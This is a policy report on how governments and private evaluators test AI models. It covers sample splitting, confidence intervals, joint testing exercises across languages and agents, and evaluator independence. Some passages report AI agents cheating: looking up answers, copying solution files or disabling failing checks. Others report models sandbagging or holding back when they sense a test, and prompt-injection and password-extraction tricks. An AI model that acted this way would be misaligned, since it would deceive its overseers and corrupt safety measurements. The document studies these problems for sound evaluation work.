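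### Drawing out what a model can do

An evaluator who does too little elicitation misses abilities that a more patient criminal would find. Too much tuning to particular questions raises the score only on those questions.

To prevent this overfitting, the Network recommends dividing the problems into separate sets. The evaluator tries out ideas by hand on an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, and improves prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the total. The evaluation set, the remaining 20 to 30%, stays unseen until tuning is finished, and only its results count. The Network describes tuning and reporting on the same data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

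Chance alone can make this mistake serious. An evaluator might try twenty prompts on the same 200 problems and report only the best score. If the model has a 10% chance of solving each problem whatever the prompt, luck will lift the best of the twenty scores to about 14%. The evaluator would then report that the model had exceeded the 12% limit, even though the best-scoring prompt was no better than the others.

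Several settings besides the prompt affect the score:

- Temperature controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words. Outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, because of how the provider's computers process requests together.
- Reasoning effort determines how much the model works through a problem before answering. More effort usually raises the score and the cost.
- The company that runs the model may store its parameters less precisely to save money, or limit how much text it can handle. Two providers can therefore offer materially different versions of the same model.
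- Safeguards may make the model refuse. If it refuses 100 of 200 hacking problems and solves 20 of the others, its score is 10%, but it has solved 20% of the problems it attempted.

The EU's rule on elicitation is stricter than the Network's, which only asks for elicitation suited to the purpose of the evaluation, and clearer about how much is enough. Appendix 3 of the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, and the tools it will have in expected use. For example, if the feared attackers are skilled criminals with their own software, testing the model through an ordinary chat window would not be enough. Signatories must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test.

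The weakness of the European rule is that it requires elicitation to match an attacker whom the developer has to describe. A developer that assumes a clumsy amateur will do less elicitation and get a lower score than one that assumes a professional gang, though both will have matched the attacker they chose. An authority that wanted comparable results would have to specify the attacker as well as the test.

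The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this duty with what eight developers reported about their own tests. The methods it lists include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyber evaluations, and repeated attempts in evaluations of weapons knowledge. The Code calls for measures like these, but a developer can report using them without showing how hard it tried.

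### Code, trial runs and transcripts

The next step, writing the evaluation code, is ordinary software engineering, but careless work can spoil a comparison between countries. The Network recommends version numbers in which a change to the first digit marks a significant change in the test. A government with results from version 1.0 then knows not to compare them with another government's results from version 2.0. The code should also consist of separate parts, so that evaluators can reuse it with another model.

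Evaluators should try the test on a small part of the data to catch faults before committing to the full run. They should keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, with separate logs for any language model that graded the answers. They should also record the model version, provider, settings and exact code version. Evaluators can't tell from an average score why a model failed, but they might find in the logs that it solved the problem and then put the answer in the wrong format.

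Evaluators therefore debug largely by reading transcripts. The Network advises them to look especially at failed runs and strange outputs, and to sort the failures into types. When there are too many transcripts to read, another language model can search them for refusals or cheating, if people check a sample of its findings. Cheating includes looking up the answers online, finding solution files left in the test environment, or disabling the check that would have failed. Evaluators can prevent some of it by cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it.

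A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when its input contains signs of a test. Sometimes the model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, and the evaluator should then report this. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it, and the Network concedes that measuring this unspoken awareness is still a matter for research. In a test of hacking ability, the model might hold back, so a low score may understate its ability, though a high score is still informative.

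The Network also suggests checking early results against the developer's published scores, because a large gap may mean that the provider is serving a faulty version of the model. This is a sensible way to find faults, but evaluators who look for mistakes only when their results differ from the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer. The remedy is preregistration, which the Network considers best practice. Before they start work with the model, evaluators write down and approve the planned experiments and a draft of how they will report the results.

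### What a score of 10% shows about a pass mark of 12%

Suppose the evaluator has done all this well, and the model solves 20 of the 200 hacking problems in the final run. Another 200 problems of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of such differences:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.1 × 0.9/200) ≈ 0.021,

where *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of problems. That is about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, here from roughly 6% to 14%.

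The score is below the 12% limit, but the interval includes 12%. A model that would solve exactly 12% of all such problems, and so should fail, has more than a one in five chance of solving 20 or fewer of these 200. A model with a true rate of 14% would still score below 12% nearly one time in five.

The government could require the whole interval to lie below 12%. On 200 problems, a model would then have to score 8% or less. This would catch most of the dangerous models, but a model with a true rate of 10%, which ought to pass, would fail about four times in five. Whether to risk passing a dangerous model or failing an acceptable one is a political choice, and the protocol should state that choice before anyone sees the score.

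More problems reduce both kinds of mistake. A score of 10% on about 865 problems would give an interval that just excludes 12%. The evaluator would need roughly 1,800 problems to have an 80% chance of excluding 12% when the model's true rate is 10%. This second calculation is a power analysis, which the Network recommends for deciding the number of items. DualChem's 600 questions are enough to show that a model scoring 67% is better than one scoring 50%, but too few to establish a difference of two percentage points.

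Splitting the data makes the final score more uncertain. If the benchmark contains only 200 problems, the recommended split leaves 40 to 60 for the final run. A score of 10% on 50 problems has a standard error of 4.2 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 18%. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets is usually what matters. An evaluator with a small benchmark might do better to tune on 40 problems and keep 160 for the final run.

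The formula also assumes that each problem gives independent information. If the 200 problems are 20 families of ten near-copies, and a model solves either all or none of each family, they count as only 20 problems and the standard error is 6.7 points. Running each problem many times wouldn't help, because repetition averages out the randomness in the model's answers without adding new kinds of problem.

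A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, addresses this last difficulty. According to ExecutiveGov, it separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A government worried about cyberattacks cares about the wider population, because attackers aren't limited to the 200 problems in the test. NIST proposes a statistical model that jointly estimates the difficulty of the problems and the ability of the AI models. In trials on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, NIST found that this method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. However, evaluators must specify the statistical model correctly, and a small institute may prefer the simple formula with a clear warning about its assumptions.

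### One model, several scores

Even a perfect sample leaves the question of what to count. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving any hacking problem at each attempt, and the evaluator lets it try several times. The score depends on the counting rule:

| Rule for counting a problem as solved | Score | Whom the score would interest |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 10% | A user who asks once |
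| At least one success in five attempts | 41% | An attacker who can try again and can tell when an attack has worked |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 65% | An attacker with more patience |
| At least three successes in five attempts | 0.9% | A user who needs dependable results |

The figures for at least one success, a measure evaluators call pass@*k*, come from 1 − (1 − 0.1)^*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. All the scores in the table are correct, but two governments using different rows could reach opposite decisions about the 12% limit, since 10% and 0.9% are below it and 41% and 65% are above it. The Network asks evaluators to choose the rule that suits the construct and to report it. For cyberattack, a pass@*k* score is usually the better choice, because an attacker loses little by failing four times.

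The software around a model can matter just as much. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. A harness is the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, obtained 62.7% with a standard harness that it uses for all developers' models. The 99.9% score came from a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

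In the Network's terms, the two harnesses differ in how the model generates its moves, and a report that gave the score from only one of them would mislead some readers. The standard harness is better for comparing Astra with a rival, and the foundation treats 62.7% as its like-for-like figure. The higher score is more relevant to what customers or attackers could do with Astra and similar software, but it reflects both the model and the harness, so it doesn't show how well Astra would do without OpenAI's features.

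The way an evaluator scores cheating can change results even more. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

Counting a cheating run as a failure gives a lower figure than counting it as a success, and leaving such runs out would normally give one in between. A model that copies a solution file might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the run out assumes that the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the others, but it may cheat mostly on the hard ones. The best course is to close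 the loophole and run the task again. Until then, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single figure. METR did not regard these results as robust.

### What the Network leaves out, and what the EU adds

The Network's guide does not cover agent evaluations such as ARC-AGI-3 and METR's tasks, which require a model to take many steps. Many of the guide's practices still apply to them, but evaluating agents raises further questions about their tools and the sealed environments in which they work. The guide also excludes red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses; propensity tests, which measure how a model tends to behave; and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help.

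These omissions limit its use for the gravest risks. It is useful to know that a model can find a flaw in a page of code, but a government also needs to know whether an agent could break into a hospital's computer systems, whether it would try unasked, and how much it would help an amateur. The UK AI Security Institute says the Network plans to evaluate agents next. Starting with automated tests was still reasonable, because members could agree on them and new evaluators will probably run them first.

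The guide covers only existing evaluations. A separate NIST draft, AI 200-2, sets out a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that the comment period ran until 6 October 2026.

The guide also doesn't cover interpreting results, but NIST AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, does. It describes three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft also covers agents. It is voluntary, and NIST took comments on it until 31 March 2026. The Network still cited the initial draft in July, so its members built an international document on an American one that NIST could still change.

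The EU's Code is broader than either because it applies to whatever method suits the risk, including red-teaming and uplift studies. It is also closer to law because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have endorsed it (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

Appendix 3 of the Code also covers practical conditions that the Network mostly leaves to the evaluator. Testing teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and the Code suggests three years of relevant work or a doctorate as possible evidence. They must receive adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power and time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. A developer would have trouble defending a much shorter period,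 though "adequate" is open to interpretation.

Signatories must report all results that help explain a systemic risk, and describe how they ran and scored each evaluation and elicited the model's capabilities. They must add at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the EU's AI Office asks. Five samples may reveal a badly worded prompt that spoiled every answer, but they are unlikely to reveal a rare fault. If the model cheated in 5% of runs, there is a 77% chance that none of the five would show it.

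The Code also requires evaluations to be at least "state of the art", which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice. It defines best practice as the methods that developers of the most advanced models accept as the best available. A developer therefore can't assume that following the Network's best-practice document is enough in Europe. The document's standard is easier to check than the Code's, because an auditor can see whether a team kept its tuning and evaluation sets apart, while experts may disagree over where the forefront of research lies.

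Neither text specifies how to treat a score of 10% with an interval from 6% to 14%. The Code requires the developer to apply a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements in the model's abilities after the test. It does not set the size of that margin, so a developer could choose two percentage points or ten, but would have to justify the choice to the AI Office.

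## What governments found when they tested the same models together

If two governments follow the same protocol on the same model, they should get roughly the same score. Members of the Network have checked this in three joint exercises, published in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They were more interested in why their results differed than in how well the models did.

### One maths test, three scores

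The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise on Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the three institutes' experts met every week while testing the model on three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 has questions about short passages, including some that the passages don't answer, to test whether the model makes things up. MMMLU tests the model's abilities in fourteen languages. GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy for the model, but the institutes mainly wanted practice in testing together.

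On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step. The American institute got 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean only 89.9%. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers in different ways. A model that runs out of space before giving its answer, or gives it in an unexpected form, can lose the mark for a problem it has solved. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, a gain of about 83 of the 1,319 questions. The British score is still slightly lower, perhaps because Britain used different worked examples from the other two, or partly by chance.

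The gap on SQuAD2.0 was larger, and debugging could not close it because the institutes had deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The scores are F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it contains.

| Institute | Prompting | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Basic instructions, no examples, no step-by-step reasoning | 73.3 |
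| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples, no step-by-step reasoning | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed instructions tuned to the benchmark, no examples, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

A government that required a score of 80 would accept the model based on the American result and reject it based on either of the others. The institutes sensibly reported the whole range of scores and the methods behind them.

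Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Some of the gap may come from how the model was tested, because the American institute gave it English reasoning examples for every question, whatever the language. The institutes suggested using examples in each language next time.

### British and American tests before release

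At about the same time, the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their developers released them. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, counted the Anthropic test and the Network's first exercise as the first real signs of collaboration between the institutes.

The two institutes covered mostly the same subjects, but with different tests. Both examined biology, hacking and software development, and for Claude they also tried to get past the safeguards. For hacking, the American institute used 40 public challenges and reported that o1 solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model it had tested. The British institute used its own set of 47 challenges, most of them private.

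This arrangement makes a developer more likely to learn of a danger, because one set of tests may catch what the other misses. It is much less likely to reveal a fault like the one in the maths test, because if the American institute had cut the model's reasoning short, the British institute would have had no score on the same challenges to compare.

Later the two institutes also divided up the subjects they tested. In September 2025 OpenAI said the American institute had looked for security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, while the British one had tried to get around its safeguards against biological misuse. This avoids duplication, but each government has to trust the other's work on the subjects it didn't test.

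### Ten languages

The second exercise tested whether a model that is safe in English is also safe in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. It gives the size of both models as 20 to 30 billion parameters, but the downloadable Mistral Large at the time had 123 billion, so anyone repeating the test would have to ask which version was used.

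The English set had 699 prompts. In 251 of them, the user tries to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, for example to make it reveal a password. The others concern privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and other crime. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts. Singapore ran both models in all ten languages, and a third model graded the answers. People at the institute responsible for each language then graded the answers too.

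Human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average across the languages, and the other's 73.7%. The report does not identify which model got which score. The other languages mostly scored a little below English, by no more than about 10 to 15 points. The models were weakest against prompts designed to trick them, where only about half the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one model. On privacy, however, English scored 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

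When an English answer and its counterpart in another language got different grades, the model had said something different in over 80% of cases. The graders' judgement accounted for the rest. In one such pair, the answers described much the same ways to disable copyright protection. The English grader thought them too vague to help a criminal, but the French grader disagreed.

Translation could also change what a prompt tested. The Canadian team, which graded Cantonese, pointed out that a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer describes an offence in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in 2016. Many Farsi prompts kept English names, which run in the opposite direction to the surrounding text. The models also often answered in a different language from the prompt. One replied to half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and to another 42% entirely in Mandarin, so its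 Cantonese result hardly measures its performance in Cantonese.

Japan also ran the tests itself, and the tricks worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. With 251 prompts, that gap is far too large to be due to chance. On about 48 privacy questions, the same model scored 91.7% in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one answer.

### A judge that misses half the harm

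The model used as a judge disagreed with the human graders most often in Japanese (18.9% of answers), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). The rate was between 6% and 9% in Farsi, French and Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages, including Cantonese. The Cantonese rate may be low partly because the test was easier, since the Canadian team didn't translate the tricks. In every other language where the institutes used them, except English, the tricks caused the most disagreement.

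The judge was usually too lenient. It tended to accept an answer that opened with a warning, even if harmful instructions followed. In a French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It refused to reveal the password but exposed it by saying that it was not "Delta012", and the judge still ruled that the model had kept the secret.

The Japanese team compared the judge with human graders on 400 answers from each model. Their figures show that an overall rate of agreement can leave out a lot.

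| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers the judge wrongly rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Overall agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |

The judge agreed with people more often on the second model because there were fewer harmful answers to miss, but it missed a larger share of them. If a regulator allowed up to 15% of answers to be unacceptable, the first model would pass on the judge's count (10%) and fail on the human count (20%). Since the judge never rejected an answer that people accepted, it could still help find some of the unacceptable answers quickly.

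The human grades weren't fully independent of the judge either. In this exercise, the graders could see which model had written each answer and what the judge had decided, which probably made them agree with the judge more often. Most languages also had few graders and little cross-checking.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) covers separate hacking tests led by Britain. These tested Mistral Large on puzzles from France and on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The summary gives no scores.

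### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

The third exercise was the Network's largest. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led one, in which two models worked as agents on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. This part covered nine languages: the earlier ten minus Cantonese and Malay, plus Hindi. The agents had simulated tools for actions such as reading files and sending messages.

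The tests used three kinds of task. In the first, the user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passes only if it refuses. In the second, the user makes a harmless request, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent should do the job and ignore the instruction. In the third, the user makes a harmless but careless request, such as asking the agent to post a batch of tweets when one of them contains a password.

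The larger, closed-weight model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks depending on the language, averaging 46%. The smaller, open-weight model passed between 14% and 35%, averaging 23%. English was slightly ahead overall, but this held for only one of the two models. Small differences between languages mean little, because a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks has a standard error of four percentage points and the main results come from a single run.

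Both models did much worse than the chatbots in the second exercise. This may well reflect a danger in giving a model tools, but the results aren't closely comparable because the models, tasks and scoring were all different. The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent couldn't carry them out, and an agent that can't use the posting tool can get the same score as one that publishes the password.

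Some failures came from the testers' mistakes. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the tool the agent needed, the tool could stop working, and even a careful agent would look worse in Telugu than in English. One simulated search tool imitated a real website but did not accept that website's syntax, so agents that tried to use it ran into trouble. Other flaws could make an agent look better than it was. Sometimes the agent treated a hidden instruction as ordinary text to copy, so it may have passed only because the trap was poorly designed. At least seven English transcripts contained signs that the agent knew it was in a simulation.

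South Korea ran the larger model at eleven temperature settings from 0 to 1, five times each, and found no significant difference in safety. France rewrote the judge's prompt. The original prompt required the judge to identify the type of task before grading it, although the testers already knew the type. The French version dropped that step, which removes one source of error, and added a question about whether any of the agent's tool calls had failed.

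This time two models served as judges. Averaged across languages, one disagreed with the human graders on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In individual languages the disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, and in most risk categories it was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One task told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges treated the request as harmless. In another, a judge recognised that the agent had started the harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal.

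The judges were again usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both judges were stricter than the human graders. Agents are harder to grade than chatbots because graders have to follow a chain of actions. But some of the increase in disagreement may come from a better method, because after the second exercise the institutes moved the judges' verdicts out of the main grading sheet so that they would influence the human graders less.

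### Changing one setting at a time

In the other part of the third exercise, the institutes looked for the settings that matter most in a test of hacking ability. Britain led this part and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They tested two open-weight models, which the report calls E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier puzzles. All three began with the same baseline, including ten attempts at each puzzle, so that their set-ups would match, and then each varied different settings.

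| What the testers changed | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Intercode score fell by about 39% | Little change |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no extra successes | Seldom reached the lower limit |
| Instructions to reason more or step by step | Intercode score fell from 67.5% to about 62% | Fell from 56.5% to between 51% and 56% |
| Removal of the Python or command-line tool | Fell most without the command line | Fell slightly without either |

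In a statistical analysis of all the runs, temperature was the only setting with a significant effect, and only on model E. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. Both models solved more than half of Intercode but only about a tenth of Cybench, so two institutes that claim to measure "hacking ability" could report very different numbers without either making an error.

The testers' settings may explain why temperature affected models E and F differently. Model F ran with extra limits that stopped it from choosing very unlikely words at any temperature, and model E did not. The British institute's online summary says that F declined and E was largely unaffected, but the full report's figures and explanation both indicate that E declined, so the summary probably swapped the labels.

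The small effect of removing tools is also not very reassuring, because the testers took away the agent's direct access to Python but left Python installed on the computer, and the agents often started it from the command line. The token limit didn't matter here mainly because these models couldn't make good use of more tokens. Model E reached the limit in 81% of its failures on Cybench, but usually because it was repeating itself. A more capable model might use the extra tokens to solve the puzzle.

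Model F solved 57% of the Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and for model E the figure was 49%. A single run could therefore have been misleading about either model. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and hardly changed after that, which suggests that evaluators could save money by stopping at five for tests like these.

Faults in the test environment accompanied 40% of model F's failures on Intercode and 13% of model E's. The instructions for one puzzle named the file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which spoiled four of the ten attempts. Another puzzle needed a file from the internet that the agent could not reach, and both models failed it every time. The percentages are rough because the testers searched the logs for phrases such as "Timeout", which can also appear when an agent tries something far too slow. Even so, a low score may mean that the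 puzzle was broken, and a government looking for dangerous abilities would want to know that before treating the score as reassuring.

### Who ran the models

Most members did not run the models in every exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did, based on the published reports.

| Member | First exercise | Second: languages and hacking | Third: agents |
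|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Commented on hacking results | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not recorded | Led and ran models | Translated and graded |
| Australia | Not recorded | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Not recorded | Supplied hacking puzzles, graded | Wrote tasks and ran models |
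| South Korea | Not recorded | Translated and graded | Ran models |
| European Union | Not recorded | Commented on hacking results | Ran models |
| Canada | Not recorded | Translated and graded | Translated and graded |
| Kenya | Not recorded | Graded | Wrote tasks, translated and graded |

More members ran models as the exercises went on. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) emphasizes the office's part in the hacking tests. The AI Office also helps enforce the AI Act, and practice with agents should help it test models under that law.

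Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. They note that the reports may leave out some of the participants' work, and that both countries may have preferred their roles. Canada is wealthy, which suggests that a lack of money does not fully explain why neither country is recorded as running a model.

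People outside government did some of the work attributed to governments. Australia drew on university researchers and specialist groups such as Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs for both later exercises, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The United States did not take part in the third exercise, but it had written the version of Cybench that the participants used.

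Adan and colleagues found that the Network had published no fourth exercise by October 2026. Since the third exercise, its members have concentrated on written guidance. The best-practice document of July 2026 reflects several of these lessons, such as keeping full logs and checking automated grades against human ones. The American institute still takes part in the Network, and Britain and Canada have said they will explore coordinated evaluations.

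### Did anyone use the results?

No regulator is known to have relied on any of the three exercises in place of its own test. The reports would be hard to use that way. In the second exercise, the Network warned readers not to take the results as a sign that a model was unsafe or fit for release. It named the two models in the language tests but did not say which got which score, and in the third exercise it did not name the models at all, so an authority could not tell from the scores which model to restrict.

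The exercises were much better at finding faults in testing. Singapore compared its score with two others, and might otherwise have kept marking correct maths answers wrong. A regulator could benefit from this without using the scores, for instance by asking a developer how it checked that its automated judge worked in Japanese.

There is little evidence that joint testing saves time or money. In the second exercise, the institutes agreed in advance on how to prompt the model for the hacking tests and used the same software, the British institute's Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes says this sped up the review and saved time afterwards, which is plausible given the debugging in the first exercise. But it gives no hours or costs and does not identify any test that a member could skip. The exercises also created a lot of new work, including translating thousands of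 prompts and about a thousand software tools.

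## Private evaluators and their independence from developers

Most of the models in the joint exercises were open-weight, so the institutes could download and test them without permission. To test an unreleased model, an evaluator needs its developer's consent. Outside government, most of the evaluators who get it are small non-profits. METR studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether their developers could lose control of them, SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, and Apollo Research looks for models that work covertly against their developers. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for outside checks on AI companies, estimates that the whole field has a few dozen organisations, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

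Private evaluators depend on the companies they test. The developer chooses the evaluator, decides how long it may work and what it may use, and usually has a say over what it publishes. It may also pay the evaluator or hire its staff. These ties can distort a report even if nobody is dishonest. If a finding could fairly be called either "a concern" or "a serious concern", an evaluator that wants access to the next model has a reason to choose the milder wording, and may do so without noticing.

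### Access: four days with Astra

OpenAI agreed to let SecureBio test GPT-6 Astra for five business days before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days, NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

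In four days, evaluators can run a set of automated questions but hardly have time to tune the prompts, read through the failures and run the test again, so a low score after four days is weak evidence of safety.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that turns down four days of testing may well get none, and the developer may still release the model on the same date.

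AEF-1 is meant to improve evaluators' position by setting minimum conditions for their work. Under it, SecureBio asks for the model in nearly the form customers will use, and also for a version without safety filters or safety training, since a criminal may find a way around both. It then publishes which versions it received, for how long, and whether the access was too limited for a sound judgement. Readers know about the four days because SecureBio disclosed them, but disclosure did not get it the other sixteen days. Evaluators could try to get them by jointly refusing to work under less than the minimum conditions, which might be feasible in such a small field. Otherwise a law would have to set the minimum.

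The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes how its member firms can arrange third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each developer to decide when to arrange one.

Access also matters for evaluators' research. NPR quotes METR as disclosing that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR deserves credit for disclosing this incentive, but disclosure does not remove it.

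### Payment: donations, fees and a common pool

METR goes furthest in refusing money. According to its *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It is funded mainly by donations and has never taken funding from an AI company. It also can't accept donations from, or directed by, employees of frontier AI companies. This rule used to be looser. METR's founder, Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule is better, because employees often own shares in the company and can lose money if an evaluator reports a serious danger.

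METR still makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. It could probably afford to pay for ordinary use, since METR's *Updates* records funding commitments of about 71 million dollars in the six months to August 2026. But an evaluator that is financially independent of a developer may still need the developer's goodwill to get access to models that aren't for sale.

Few evaluators could raise that much in donations. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as they are in older industries. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others. It discloses whether each company paid, and never accepts funding that depends on the results. This prevents a company from paying for a good result, but some milder pressure remains, because a company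 that likes the report is more likely to use SecureBio again.

Anthropic chose a much larger evaluator in September 2026. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would evaluate and attack Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies.

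Accenture's revenue is about 70 billion dollars a year. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, it would add only about 0.3% to its annual revenue, so Accenture as a whole would not depend on the evaluation fee. Its other business with Anthropic is a bigger worry, because a damning report on Claude, Anthropic's model, would make Claude harder for Accenture to promote. Financial auditors have faced the same conflict. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about 25 million dollars for auditing and 27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

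On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on embedded evaluators. They wrote that these evaluators must not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, must not accept payment that depends on their findings, and "should not have other significant commercial business with them", as AFP quotes the letter. Accenture does not meet the last condition if the joint business group counts as significant business.

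Anthropic says that in the long term funding "should come from pooled or government sources". Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening its founding members to provide the first money. A company that pays an evaluator directly can withdraw the whole fee if it resents a report, whereas one of five equal contributors to a fund can withdraw only a fifth of the money. Compulsory contributions would remove even that smaller threat. But if the Forum's members decided which evaluators received the money, they would still be choosing their own evaluators.

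### The next contract and the next job

Anthropic's arrangements with SecureBio show how the prospect of further work can affect an evaluator. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Starting with a trial period may be reasonable, but it means SecureBio has to criticise Anthropic's work while Anthropic decides whether to expand its role. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a mild review reflects the quality of the report or SecureBio's hope for a larger role.

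*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. If every auditor gets the same minimum time, documents and right to publish, a developer gains less by choosing the most obliging one, but it could still choose the least competent. Assigning auditors at random would prevent this, provided that every auditor in the pool is qualified.

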